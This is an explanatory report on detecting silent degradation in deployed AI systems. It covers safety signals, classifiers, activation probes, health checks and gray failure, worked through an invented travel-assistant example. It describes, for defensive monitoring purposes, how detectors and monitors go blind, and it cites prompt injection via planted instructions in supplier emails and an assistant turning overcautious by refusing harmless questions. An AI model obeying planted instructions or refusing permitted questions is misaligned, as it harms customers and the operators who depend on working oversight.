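# Detecting silent degradation in deployed AI systems

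## How deployed models are served and where safety signals come from

Silent degradation is a loss of quality, safety or detection in a running AI system that produces no error or alert. A chatbot with this kind of fault keeps giving answers that look ordinary. The answers may have become less accurate after a software update. Or they may be as good as before, but operators have stopped receiving the data they use to spot dangerous behaviour, so an exchange that would have been flagged last week now goes unnoticed.

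Faults in a language model tend to be harder to see than faults in ordinary web software. A broken web page usually returns an error code, which a monitoring program can count, but a faulty model usually returns fluent text. Its operators therefore have to measure other things, such as the ratings that separate classifiers give the text or the actions that the model requested. A safety signal is any data from a running AI system that helps show whether its behaviour is safe. A detector reads one or more safety signals and flags possible harm or misbehaviour. The detection channel is the whole route from a signal through its detector to a person or system that can act, and it fails if any part of it fails.

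### From the customer to the model

Calder Travel, an invented company used as an example from here on, sells flights and hotels. Its website offers an assistant that runs on a large language model, which a separate hosting company operates on its own chips. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Calder's software reaches the host through an application programming interface (API), an address where one program sends requests to another. The assistant makes about 40,000 requests a day to the model. One request starts when a customer writes that the airline has cancelled her flight to Lisbon and that she wants her money back.

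Before sending her message on, Calder's application adds standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and a list of tools, which are functions that the model can call and the application runs. Calder's tools look up a booking, open an email from a supplier and issue a refund. The application can also attach a code that stands for the customer. OpenAI accepts such a code and uses it to help find people who may be breaking its usage policies, according to *Create chat completion*, its reference page for one widely used API. It recommends that companies scramble the username or email address first, so that the code doesn't identify anyone by name.

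The request then goes to a gateway. LiteLLM, which makes an open-source gateway, describes one in *What Is an AI Gateway?* as a single address in front of every model a company uses, where software authenticates the caller, applies safety checks and picks the model. Everything behind the gateway that it needs to get an answer is upstream of it. According to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, the gateway also translates each request into the chosen provider's format and translates the response back into a standard one. Any signal that the translation omits never reaches the application. The gateway's own records show the cost and delay of each request, the team or user behind it, and any safety checks that fired. Calder's gateway also lists a second host running the same model and sends traffic there when the first is overloaded.

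An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that outputs only a verdict, rates the customer's message before the main model receives it. Microsoft attaches such classifiers to most of the models it hosts on its Azure service. They rate text in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) at four levels from "safe" to "high". Optional classifiers give a yes-or-no verdict on attempts to make the model break its rules, including instructions that an outsider has planted in a document the model will read. Microsoft trained and tested the four main text classifiers on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so a "safe" rating is less well supported for a message in Polish than for one in German.

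### Tokens, activations and reasoning

The inference server is the software that loads the model onto chips and runs it. It processes text as tokens, short pieces such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a comma. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the reply so far is "Your refund will arrive within", the model might give "five" a probability of 0.60, "seven" 0.25 and "ten" 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread over all other tokens.

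A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of such a probability. For "five" it is −0.51, for "seven" −1.39 and for "ten" −2.30. A token with probability 1 has a logprob of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of token probabilities along a sentence into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.27, and their logprobs of −0.11, −0.51 and −0.69 sum to −1.31, the logarithm of 0.27. A low logprob means that the model had other likely continuations or that the server selected an unlikely one. It does not measure truth, since a model can assign a high probability to a false statement.

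Servers usually select tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a healthy system can answer the same question differently twice, and a changed answer alone is weak evidence of a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering account of faults in the service behind its Claude models, describes a common refinement in which the server considers only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The probabilities also depend on the hardware and how the model is optimised for it. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each of which needs its own optimisations. Its routing is also "sticky", so a customer whose first request reaches a faulty server will probably reach the same server again.

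OpenAI's documentation says its API can return the logprob of each output token and up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, if the request asks for them and the model supports the option. vLLM, the open-source inference server that Calder's host uses, also returns logprobs only when a request asks for them.

While computing these probabilities, the model produces internal activations, long lists of numbers for each token at each layer of its network. Normally the server discards them. A probe is a small classifier that reads them first. In its simplest form, a linear probe, it multiplies the activations x of each of the n tokens by a learned list of weights w and takes the average:

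score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it for closer inspection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Checking every exchange with a second language model can double the cost of serving, whereas a probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. The researchers' system relies on the probe when its score is very low or very high and uses a language model only for scores in between. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost, though with wide error bars. The study informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing Gemini. It also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason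 may be that the formula averages over all tokens, which dilutes a harmful passage of 50 tokens in a prompt of 10,000. Probes that use the highest-scoring token or short window did better.

Many current models generate reasoning text before the answer, where they break down the problem and try approaches. For the Lisbon request, the model might write that the airline cancelled, that the fare rules allow a full refund and that the booking needs checking first. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains that the server returns this text in a separate field from the answer when the operator has set a parser that can tell the two apart. Reasoning text can show an intention before the model acts on it.

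The model cannot issue the refund itself, so it outputs a tool call, a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments, here a booking number and an amount. Calder's application runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which continues. A log of these calls is the closest thing to a record of the assistant's actions, as opposed to its text.

Each response also carries the name of the model that produced it. The serving software fills in this name, which can stay the same when the underlying software changes. OpenAI also used to supply a fingerprint of the backend configuration but has since marked it as deprecated.

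### From the answer to the archive

An output classifier rates the reply before the customer receives it. Some harmful replies look innocent on their own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an attacker who instructs a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange. This cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half but raised computing costs by 50 percent. To reduce those costs, Anthropic added a probe that screens all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. The complete system adds about 1 percent to the cost of serving.

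The gateway and the application then write their logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a shared format for such records that is still in development, has fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the number of tokens and the reason the output stopped. Recording messages is opt-in because they are likely to contain personal data. The record of a model call keeps the arguments of tool calls inside those messages, so a company that uses the defaults may have a record that a conversation took place but not of what the assistant tried to do. The record may also name a provider other than the company that served the model, since many hosts imitate OpenAI's interface.

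Offline monitors check the stored records afterwards. They can use slower and more expensive models than a classifier that delays the reply, and they can compare many conversations from one account. Microsoft uses offline monitoring alongside its classifiers to detect violations of its terms. However, offline monitors catch problems late, so a wrongful refund has already been paid by the time they flag it.

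User reports are the slowest signal, but sometimes they are the only one that detects a problem. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it investigated only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate infrastructure faults. Its own evaluations had not captured the degradation users described.

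### Who can see which signal

Most signals arise on the inference server, so who can see them depends largely on who runs it. The developer often runs the server for a closed model, but any host can run an open-weight model, and the developer sees none of the traffic when someone else hosts it.

| Signal | Operator of the inference server | Company building on the API | Outside auditor with an ordinary account |
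|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier verdicts | All from its own classifiers | Those the API returns, plus any from its own classifiers | Those the API returns for the auditor's test requests |
| Token probabilities | All | A limited number per token, where offered | Same as the company, for test requests |
| Reasoning text | Full | Full, summarised or absent | Same as the company, for test requests |
| Internal activations | All | None | None |
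| Tool-call log | The calls and the results sent back | The calls, the results and their real effects | Only calls in the auditor's own tests |
| Model name and version | The exact software and parameters | The name in the response | The name in the response |
| User reports | Those that users send to it | Those that its customers send to it | Public complaints |

An operator could technically collect all the signals from its deployed model, but privacy controls can limit which ones its staff may inspect. Anthropic's controls restrict when its engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, and this slowed its search for the faults of August 2025. An auditor needs the operator's cooperation to get activations or real traffic.

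Access to reasoning text varies most. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, API customers never receive Claude's raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models omit it by default and return an empty field with an encrypted copy of the reasoning. OpenAI also withholds the raw text but reports its token count. Customers can lose access by upgrading to a newer model. On Amazon's hosting service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Open-weight models give more access. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that whoever runs its gpt-oss models can use the raw reasoning for analysis and safety research, but advises against showing it to end users.

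### Calder's three detectors

Calder chose an open-weight model partly for this access. The model's host passes on the raw reasoning and attaches the results from its own input and output classifiers to every response. Calder has built three detectors that use this data.

- The content detector reads the classifier verdicts. It flags any exchange with a rating of medium or high and any suspected attack on the model's instructions, about 80 exchanges a day.
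- The reasoning detector is a small language model that reads the reasoning text beside the tool-call log. It flags actions that the customer did not ask for, such as a refund that the reasoning traces to a sentence in a supplier's email. It raises about 20 flags a day.
- The confidence detector averages the logprobs in each reply and flags averages below −1.0, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 37 percent. Calder uses it to catch shaky statements about visas and fare rules, and it raises about 400 flags a day.

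The flags go to a queue that Calder's duty staff read. All three detectors run on Calder's own machines but depend on data from upstream. The content detector needs the host's classifiers, the reasoning detector needs the host's parser, and the confidence detector needs every request to include the setting that turns on logprobs. The gateway must preserve all of this in translation, whichever of the two hosts answers.

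### Metrics, alerts, incidents and canary releases

A flag concerns one exchange. To watch the system as a whole, operators track metrics over time, such as flags per hour or the share of requests that end in an error. An alert is an automatic message to a person when a metric crosses a preset limit. An incident is an event serious enough that the operator assigns someone to lead a response, keeps a record of it and decides when it is over. Many alerts never become incidents, and an incident can begin without an alert. Anthropic's began with complaints from users.

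Operators also try to catch faults before they reach most users. In a canary release, they send a small share of traffic to the changed system, compare its metrics with those of the unchanged system, and extend the change only if nothing looks wrong. In 2025 Anthropic used small canary groups alongside benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, but the August faults still got through. Canaries can miss faults partly because they handle few requests. If Calder's host tries a new server version on 1 percent of requests, about 400 of Calder's requests a day will reach it. A fault that spoils one reply in 200 will spoil an average of two of Calder's replies a day, and none on about 13 percent of days.

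## What makes a degradation silent

A degradation is silent when the system has got worse since some earlier reference time but every measurement its operators watch has stayed within its normal range. The reference time matters because some faults are there from the start. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists as a silent failure an Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. If the chatbot had given that answer since its launch, it had failed silently but had not degraded.

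Bajaj defines silence relative to the measurements M₁, M₂, … Mₙ that an operator has deployed. Let δ equal 1 if at least one of them falls outside its normal range while the system is failing, and 0 if none does. The failure is silent when δ = 0, so the same fault can be silent at one company and obvious at another that measures more. Bajaj calls the silence incidental if the operator could have deployed a measurement that would have detected the failure, and structural if no use of the available signals would have. The classification depends on which signals an observer can access. A change that shows up only in a model's internal activations is structurally silent for Calder, which can't read them, and incidentally silent for the host, which can.

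Bajaj classed 53 percent of 36 documented public incidents as silent. That figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are, because undiscovered failures cannot appear in such a collection and faults that engineers fixed within minutes rarely reach a court or a newspaper. One of her six classes, failures of the evaluation system itself, also counts as silent by definition.

### Four cases, an outage and data drift

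The table separates four cases of silent degradation from two conditions that people often confuse with them. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Example at Calder | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Worse outputs | The assistant starts to misstate refund deadlines | Ask 200 fare questions with known answers. The score has fallen from 94% to 85% |
| Changed safety behaviour | The assistant starts to obey instructions planted in suppliers' emails | Send 200 mock emails with planted instructions. The assistant obeys 14, up from 2 |
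| Missing signal | The second host returns no reasoning text, so the reasoning detector has nothing to read | Count the responses with usable reasoning text. Their share has fallen from 99% to 70% |
| Failed recognition | Reasoning text arrives in a new style, and the reasoning detector passes everything | Give the detector a harmless example that it must flag. No flag appears |
| Outage | The host's servers go down | Send any request. It returns an error or times out |
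| Data drift | An airline strike brings a wave of refund questions | Compare this week's questions with last month's. Refunds have risen from 30% to 55% |

Outputs can get worse even when the model is working perfectly. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, describe a fault they found while stress-testing a gateway. Two processes handled messages from the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added its own turn and saved the result, so the later save erased the turn the other had just added. At Calder, a customer might write "cancel the return flight" and, a second later, "but keep the hotel", and the model would receive only one of these messages. Every request returned a success code, and delays and error rates looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because scores fell on a separate test of consistency across long conversations. Their catalogue has only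 five faults, too few to show how often this happens. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) points out that when one AI agent passes its work to another, the visible error may also appear far from its cause.

An AI system's answers can change without getting worse. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and got different answers to 25.5 percent of the questions. Random token selection alone would probably have changed some of those answers even if both tests had been given on the same afternoon. A score against known answers is easier to interpret. Guan and colleagues' rule is to raise an alarm when the current score falls below the original score by more than a fixed margin. With an original score of 94 percent and a margin of 4 points, Calder's alarm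 would go off below 90 percent.

Safety behaviour needs its own test because it can change while accuracy holds steady or improves. An assistant that obeys a planted instruction to refund a stranger may still write polite replies and quote the fare rules correctly. An assistant can also become too cautious and refuse harmless questions, such as those about travelling with medicines. Guan and colleagues note that an update meant to improve one ability can damage another. They cite an evaluation in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed over time in how they handled sensitive questions, mathematics and programming.

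An operator can easily count empty reasoning fields. Recognition failures are harder to count because the data still arrives, and the detector still runs and returns "safe" each time. Calder's confidence detector could fail this way after a model update. Suppose the new version assigns slightly higher probabilities to everything it writes, so the average logprob of every reply rises by 0.2. The shakiest replies still have the lowest averages, but a reply that used to score −1.1 now scores −0.9 and passes the threshold of −1.0.

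Medical models have shown a similar pattern. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their stated probabilities drifted away from the true rates. Monitoring only the ranking would have missed this drift.

A monitor can also track a quantity that has little to do with the failure. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models that carried a growing dialogue history lost accuracy within the first 20 turns. Measures of coherence and stability did not fall with accuracy, because the failing models' replies became more alike and each still followed from the last. An alarm for falling coherence would have missed the loss, and although an alarm for any change would have gone off, the direction of the change did not indicate whether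 the answers were right. The loss also came before any detector had a normal period to compare against. The researchers evaluated early-warning tests in three ways, and no test passed any of the three evaluations.

Data drift is a change in the inputs, and it doesn't necessarily mean that anything is broken. An operator can measure it by comparing two periods. Suppose refunds, bookings and other matters made up 30, 50 and 20 percent of last month's questions and make up 55, 30 and 15 percent of this week's. The total variation distance, a standard measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (25 + 20 + 5) / 2 = 25 percentage points. If the distance exceeds a limit chosen in advance, the inputs have drifted. Calder can keep drift from affecting its other measurements by using a fixed set of test questions that it wrote itself, because those questions stay the same when its customers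 change.

Drift can still cause a degradation, for example if more customers start writing in a language the classifiers handle badly. Guan and colleagues also distinguish concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. If an airline shortens its refund deadline from 30 days to 14, an assistant that still says 30 has got worse, even though neither the model nor the customers have changed. Calder's test would miss this too until someone updated the answer key.

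### Gray failure

Cloud engineers described a closely related problem before chatbots were common. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In the paper's model, a monitor inside the system collects evidence about its health, and a recovery mechanism acts on the monitor's findings. The system's users, which may be people or other programs, also observe its health. Gray failure occurs when at least one user observes that the system is unhealthy while the monitor observes that it is healthy. The monitor therefore doesn't trigger the recovery mechanism.

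The monitor's check often takes a different route from the users' requests. In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines lost their external network connection, for example because of a driver bug. The program that managed them still received their heartbeats, the regular messages that show a machine is running, because those messages first travelled over a local connection inside the host computer. Repairs began only when a customer reported the problem. A check at Calder could fail in the same way if the gateway sent the host a request every minute to check whether its server was running, but never checked the reasoning text.

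Spare equipment can make gray failure worse. Network software routes traffic around a dead switch but usually not around one that loses only some of the data. Suppose a request fans out to m servers, and the traffic to each one crosses one of n switches at random. The chance that the request meets one particular faulty switch is

1 − ((n − 1) / n)ᵐ

With four switches and ten servers, that probability is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent. An assistant that makes ten model calls to settle a refund has the same chance of reaching a faulty server at least once, if each call goes to one of four servers at random and one is faulty. With "sticky" routing, which tends to send a customer's calls to the same server, about a quarter of customers would instead get the faulty server for nearly every call.

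Huang and colleagues found that gray failures tend to develop in stages. A minor fault has no visible effect at first, then users notice it, and eventually it takes the system down and monitoring detects it. Their typical example is a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up memory. Many faults in AI systems have no such final stage. For example, a setting that removes reasoning text can stay wrong for months without causing a crash.

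The loss of a detector also fits the definition poorly. When reasoning text disappears, customers still get good answers and have nothing to complain about. The reasoning detector is also a user of the host's service, but if it treats an empty field as text with nothing to flag, it registers no problem either. Huang and colleagues class this combination, in which neither the monitor nor any user observes a fault, as no failure, or at most a minor hidden one. For an AI operator it could be the most dangerous combination, because customer complaints, which exposed the Azure faults and Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025, would not expose it.

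Huang and colleagues attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, but they base this on their experience and a handful of cases rather than a count of incidents. The idea has lasted at Azure. Li and Huang (2024) made the same argument with several case studies in *Gray Failure*, a conference talk that reused the paper's title.

### What zero alerts can mean

Suppose a detector normally raises two alerts an hour and has now raised none for three hours. Either nothing happened that it should have flagged, or it is down. To weigh these explanations, an operator needs to know how often the detector is down. Suppose it is down 1 percent of the time, or about three and a half days a year.

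If alerts arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, a working detector will raise none in t hours with probability e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A detector that is down will certainly raise none. By Bayes' rule, with p as the prior chance that the detector is down,

P(down, given silence) = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−λt))

Here λt is 6 and e^(−6) is about 0.0025. Out of 10,000 three-hour periods, the detector would be down in 100, all of them silent. It would be working in the other 9,900, of which only about 25 would be silent. The detector is therefore down in 100 of the about 125 silent periods, so three hours of silence raise the chance that it is down from 1 percent to about 80 percent.

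Now suppose the detector normally raises an average of one alert every 20 hours. It works in the same 9,900 periods, but about 8,520 of them are silent. The detector is down in only 100 of the roughly 8,620 silent periods, so a silent period raises the chance that it is down from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent.

Calder's detectors cover this whole range. The last row of the table is based on two assumptions. The first is that about one of the reasoning detector's 20 daily flags concerns an instruction planted in an email, and the second is that the detector can stop catching these instructions while the rest of it still works.

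| Flag | Normal rate per hour | Chance of failure after 3 silent hours | Silence needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence reply | 16.7 | Over 99.9% | 22 minutes |
| Harmful content or suspected attack | 3.3 | 99.6% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Any action the customer did not ask for | 0.83 | 11% | 7 hours |
| Planted instruction only | 0.05 | 1.2% | 5 days |

A lack of alerts is therefore good evidence of a fault when alerts are normally common, but almost no evidence when they are rare. This is a problem for safety because the events that worry operators most tend to be rare. If the detector failed only on planted instructions, its daily total would fall from about 20 alerts to 19, and no one would notice.

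The formula also often overstates how strongly silence indicates failure. Traffic falls at night, and if Calder receives a tenth of its usual requests between 2 and 5 a.m., three hours without an alert from the content detector raise the chance of failure only to 2.7 percent. Alerts may also come in bursts, as when one attacker tries 30 prompts in a row, which makes the gaps between bursts longer than the formula predicts.

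Partial failure is even harder to spot. Suppose a fault makes the detector with two alerts an hour miss half of what it should flag, and the prior probability of this fault is again 1 percent. Seeing three alerts in three hours instead of the usual six raises the probability of the fault to only about 2.5 percent. A full day at that rate, with 24 alerts instead of 48, raises it to 94 percent. For rare events, operators can avoid the wait by sending known-positive tests, which are harmless inputs that a working detector must flag.

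### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. Control room staff relied on its sounds and on-screen messages to learn when a power line had switched off or a voltage had crossed a limit. According to the official US-Canadian investigation, the last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The software then apparently stalled while processing an alarm, and a backlog of new data built up. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements and sending them to neighbouring grid operators.

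FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. At 14:32 AEP, a neighbouring utility, called about a line the two companies shared, which had switched off and on again a few minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment on site, and the operator replied that, with no alarms, he saw no problem. Another major line had already failed at 15:05 after touching a tree, and two more failed at 15:32 and 15:41.

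The computer support staff knew about part of the problem. The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, and the program moved, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the support staff, who did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms had returned. In the terms used above, this comes closest to failed recognition, since the data arrived and the program ran but produced no alarms.

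At 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the last alarm, an operator told the support staff that nothing on his screens seemed to be updating. Meanwhile, the load from the failed lines had shifted onto others. At 16:05:57 another major line switched off, and the failure cascaded across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

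Besides the alarm failure, the investigators blamed overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid's weaknesses, and inadequate support from the regional organisations that oversaw it. Still, they concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed. Its operators did not try, and for most of the afternoon they did not know they had any reason to. FirstEnergy's staff told the investigators that the alarm software had failed before, yet the company had no alarm to warn operators when this happened.

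## Health endpoints and how they report upstream capabilities

When FirstEnergy's support staff restarted their server, its diagnostics checked that the right processes were running, but not that alarms were reaching the control room. Most automatic checks on web services have a similar limit. A health endpoint is an address where a service reports its condition to other machines, usually a path such as /health. Another program requests it every few seconds and acts on the reply, often without involving a person. The most important part of the reply is its HTTP status code, the three-digit number in every web response. Codes in the 200s mean success, 300s redirect the caller to another address, and 400s and 500s are errors.

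### Startup, liveness and readiness

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across many machines, with each program in an isolated package called a container. It has three kinds of health check, which differ mainly in what happens after a failure. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* calls these checks probes, but they are unrelated to the probes that read a model's activations.

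| Check | When it runs | What Kubernetes does after repeated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Only while the program starts. The liveness check waits for it to pass | Kills the container and usually restarts it |
| Liveness | Throughout | Kills the container and usually restarts it |
| Readiness | Throughout | Stops sending it traffic but leaves it running |

Startup checks matter for language models because a server can take several minutes to load a large model. In one example from the Kubernetes documentation, the startup check runs every 10 seconds and may fail 30 times, which gives the program five minutes to start. With that setting, Kubernetes would repeatedly kill and restart a server that needs eight minutes to load its model, and the model would never come into service.

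The liveness check is meant to catch a program that is running but stuck. By default, Kubernetes runs the check every 10 seconds, counts it as failed if no answer comes within one second, and restarts the program after three failures in a row. A busy server can also fail this check. When it restarts, its requests move to the remaining servers, which may slow down enough to fail as well. The Kubernetes documentation warns about such cascades. For a program that can't work without another service, it suggests a liveness check that covers only the program itself and a readiness check that also covers the other service.

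Kubernetes makes these decisions with very little information. An HTTP check passes on any status code from 200 to 399, and Kubernetes ignores the response body. A 200 response with the body "classifier offline" therefore passes. So does a redirect to a different host, which can happen if someone mistakenly puts the health endpoint behind a company login page. If a container has no check, Kubernetes treats the result as a success.

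### Shallow and deep checks

A shallow check examines only the server itself, such as whether its processes are running and its disk works. A deep check also tests the services that the server depends on. An AWS demonstration points a small recommendation service at a database table that doesn't exist. With shallow checks, every server still reports that it is healthy, even though the service can no longer fetch recommendations. Calder's application would also report that it is healthy under a shallow check if its model host went down.

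Deep checks can find such faults. Haken, in *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, gives an example in which a network fault makes 20 percent of database queries from one group of servers time out. Each health check sends a database query, and after enough consecutive failures the load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers, stops using the affected ones. This can be slow when a fault is partial. If the load balancer waits for three failures in a row and each check has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, removing a server takes an average of 155 checks, or about 26 minutes at one check every 10 seconds.

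Deep checks carry a greater danger because servers usually share their dependencies. If ten servers query one database and it has a brief fault, all ten fail their checks at once, although nothing is wrong with any of them. Haken warns that Amazon's auto-scaling service, which replaces unhealthy servers, may then start to replace the whole fleet. Users have to wait for the new servers to start, which can take much longer than the fault would have lasted.

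Cloudsoft, a consultancy, describes a case where this happened repeatedly. Under heavy load, a client's database became slow, the deep checks timed out, and the load balancer removed the application servers while the auto-scaler replaced them. With no application running, the load on the database dropped to zero, the checks passed again, and the cycle started over. Each outage lasted a few minutes, but the alerts paged someone only after 15 minutes of downtime, so nobody was paged.

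Deep checks can also make minor dependencies critical. Suppose Calder's check covers five services, each of which works 99.9 percent of the time, with independent faults. All five work at once 99.5 percent of the time (0.999⁵), so the check would take Calder's assistant offline for about 44 hours a year. If only the model host is essential, the assistant should be offline for only about 9 hours. AWS's *Failure Management* therefore recommends that deep checks cover only the dependencies a service can't work without.

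When every server fails its health check, Amazon's load balancers send traffic to all of them, because the checks may be wrong. Engineers call this failing open. Route 53, Amazon's system for translating domain names into addresses, also fails open. AWS explains that an application can fail its health checks and still respond to users. The term also describes a service that keeps answering when a safety check is unavailable, while a service that refuses requests when the check is unavailable fails closed.

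Amazon's engineers are sceptical of failing open because it is hard to test fully, and they don't rely on it alone, according to an article by David Yanacek of AWS that Cui summarises in *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6*. Where no such safeguard exists, Yanacek advises using only shallow checks on the load balancer and testing dependencies from a separate monitoring system. That system should stop and call a person before taking a drastic step, such as shutting down a whole fleet. It should also compare servers with each other, because many load balancers prefer the server with the fewest requests in progress, so a broken server that fails quickly can attract more traffic than a healthy one. A model server that returned short, broken replies could attract extra traffic in the same way.

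Haken advises operators to keep deep checks out of auto-scaling and to detect broken servers separately. Each server regularly writes its condition and the time to a shared table. A separate program reads the table every minute and marks a server as unhealthy if its entry shows a fault or is more than, say, five minutes old. The program should also limit how quickly servers are replaced, for example to one a minute, and alert a person if it would exceed that limit.

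Calder needs to know when its safety signals are lost, but it needs to report the loss somewhere other than the readiness check. All copies of its application get their reasoning text from the same hosts. If a copy counted as ready only while reasoning text was arriving, a parser fault at the main host could take every copy out of service, and customers would lose a working assistant. If the load balancer failed open instead, traffic would continue and the check would have no effect.

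### What inference servers return

The health endpoint of vLLM, which Calder's host uses, returns only a status code, which is 503 if the engine that runs the model is dead and 200 otherwise. vLLM servers that only prepare requests for other servers have no engine and always return 200. The check does not cover the reasoning parser, the logprobs or any classifier attached to the model.

Even the basic check has not always worked. In a 2025 forum thread, *V1 Engine child process dies unnoticed; check_health() is a no-op*, a user of a new version of vLLM's engine reported that its health check only wrote a line to a log. If the engine crashed, the main program kept sending it requests and waiting for answers, without raising an error. A maintainer replied that a crash was supposed to shut the server down, that anything else was a bug, and that vLLM should have an explicit check as a backup.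 This is one user's account, but the code quoted in the thread shows that the check tested nothing.

Several other servers share a set of endpoints called the Open Inference Protocol. According to Seldon, which makes software for running models, NVIDIA's Triton server, TensorFlow Serving and ONNX Runtime Server all endorse it. KServe's *Open Inference Protocol (V2 Inference Protocol)* defines one endpoint for whether the server can receive requests, another for whether all its models are ready and a third for a single model. The complete reply to the third is:

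```json
{ "name": "model_name", "ready": true }
```

OpenVINO's *KServe compatible RESTful API* returns even less, giving server readiness as a status code with an empty body. The protocol also has metadata endpoints, which return the server's version, the model's input and output formats, and a list of "extensions" the server supports. A host could add an entry such as "reasoning_text" to that list, but KServe defines no standard extensions, so a customer's software would not recognise the entry unless the host and customer had agreed on it.

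Triton can run vLLM as its engine. NVIDIA's *vLLM Health Check (BETA)* describes an option, off by default, that checks the engine whenever a request arrives and marks the model as not ready if the check fails. Even with the option on, an engine failure on an idle server goes undetected until the next request.

NVIDIA's Dynamo distributes requests across model servers called workers. According to NVIDIA's *Health Check Reference*, its front end responds to a health check with code 200, the status "healthy" and a list of the workers it can find, even if that list is empty. A monitor that checks only the code would therefore not detect that the front end has no workers.

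Dynamo also offers a better test that exercises the engine itself, though it too is off by default. If a worker has produced nothing for 10 seconds, the system can send it a small request along the normal route and wait up to three seconds for an answer. Normal traffic postpones the test even if the output never reaches the customer, so NVIDIA cautions that the method shows the engine is making progress, not that every request finishes.

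A health check can also skip the model on purpose. Some hosting platforms shut down idle machines to save money, and a health check that reaches the model can make an idle machine look busy. llama-gguf-inference's *Source code for health_server* avoids this with a separate small server that always returns 200 and never contacts the model. The platform can then shut down idle machines, but Calder would learn nothing from this check about the model or the safety signals.

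### Model listings

Model listings come closer to what Calder needs. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests for many models to many hosts, publishes a "supported_parameters" list of the settings each model accepts. Customers can filter for models that support a particular setting, such as tool calls.

Nous Research, an AI company, publishes a listing in the same format. Its entry for a Sakana model named Fugu Ultra includes settings for reasoning and tools but none for logprobs, so Calder could see that its confidence detector would have no data if it switched to that model. The nearest thing to a safety signal in the entry is a yes-or-no field called "is_moderated", which is set to false. The field doesn't name a classifier or the categories it covers, and it can't show whether the classifier is working today.

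A listing states what customers may request. It can stay the same for months while a fault removes the signal from every response. It can also hide differences between hosts. OpenRouter has a separate call that lists every host of a given model. Chatoyant, an open-source program that reads this list, has fields in its code for each host's status, supported parameters and quantization. Quantization means storing the model's weights with fewer digits, which saves memory and can change the answers.

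OpenRouter may also send a request to a host that does not support all of the request's settings. Customers can prevent this with "require_parameters", but OpenRouter's list of routing options gives its default as false. Backup hosts are on by default. If Calder used this service and asked for logprobs, OpenRouter could move its traffic on a busy afternoon to a host that doesn't return them, without any change to the listing or Calder's settings.

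### A draft standard for health reports

A health endpoint can return more than a status code. *Health Check Response Format for HTTP APIs* (Nadareishvili, 2021) proposed a common format for these responses. It was a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expired in April 2022 without becoming a standard, although some software uses it.

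The draft defines three states: "pass" (healthy), "warn" (healthy with some concerns) and "fail" (unhealthy). A missing safety signal fits "warn" well, because the assistant can still answer customers. But the draft requires a success code for "warn", so software that reads only the code, as Kubernetes does, can't distinguish it from "pass".

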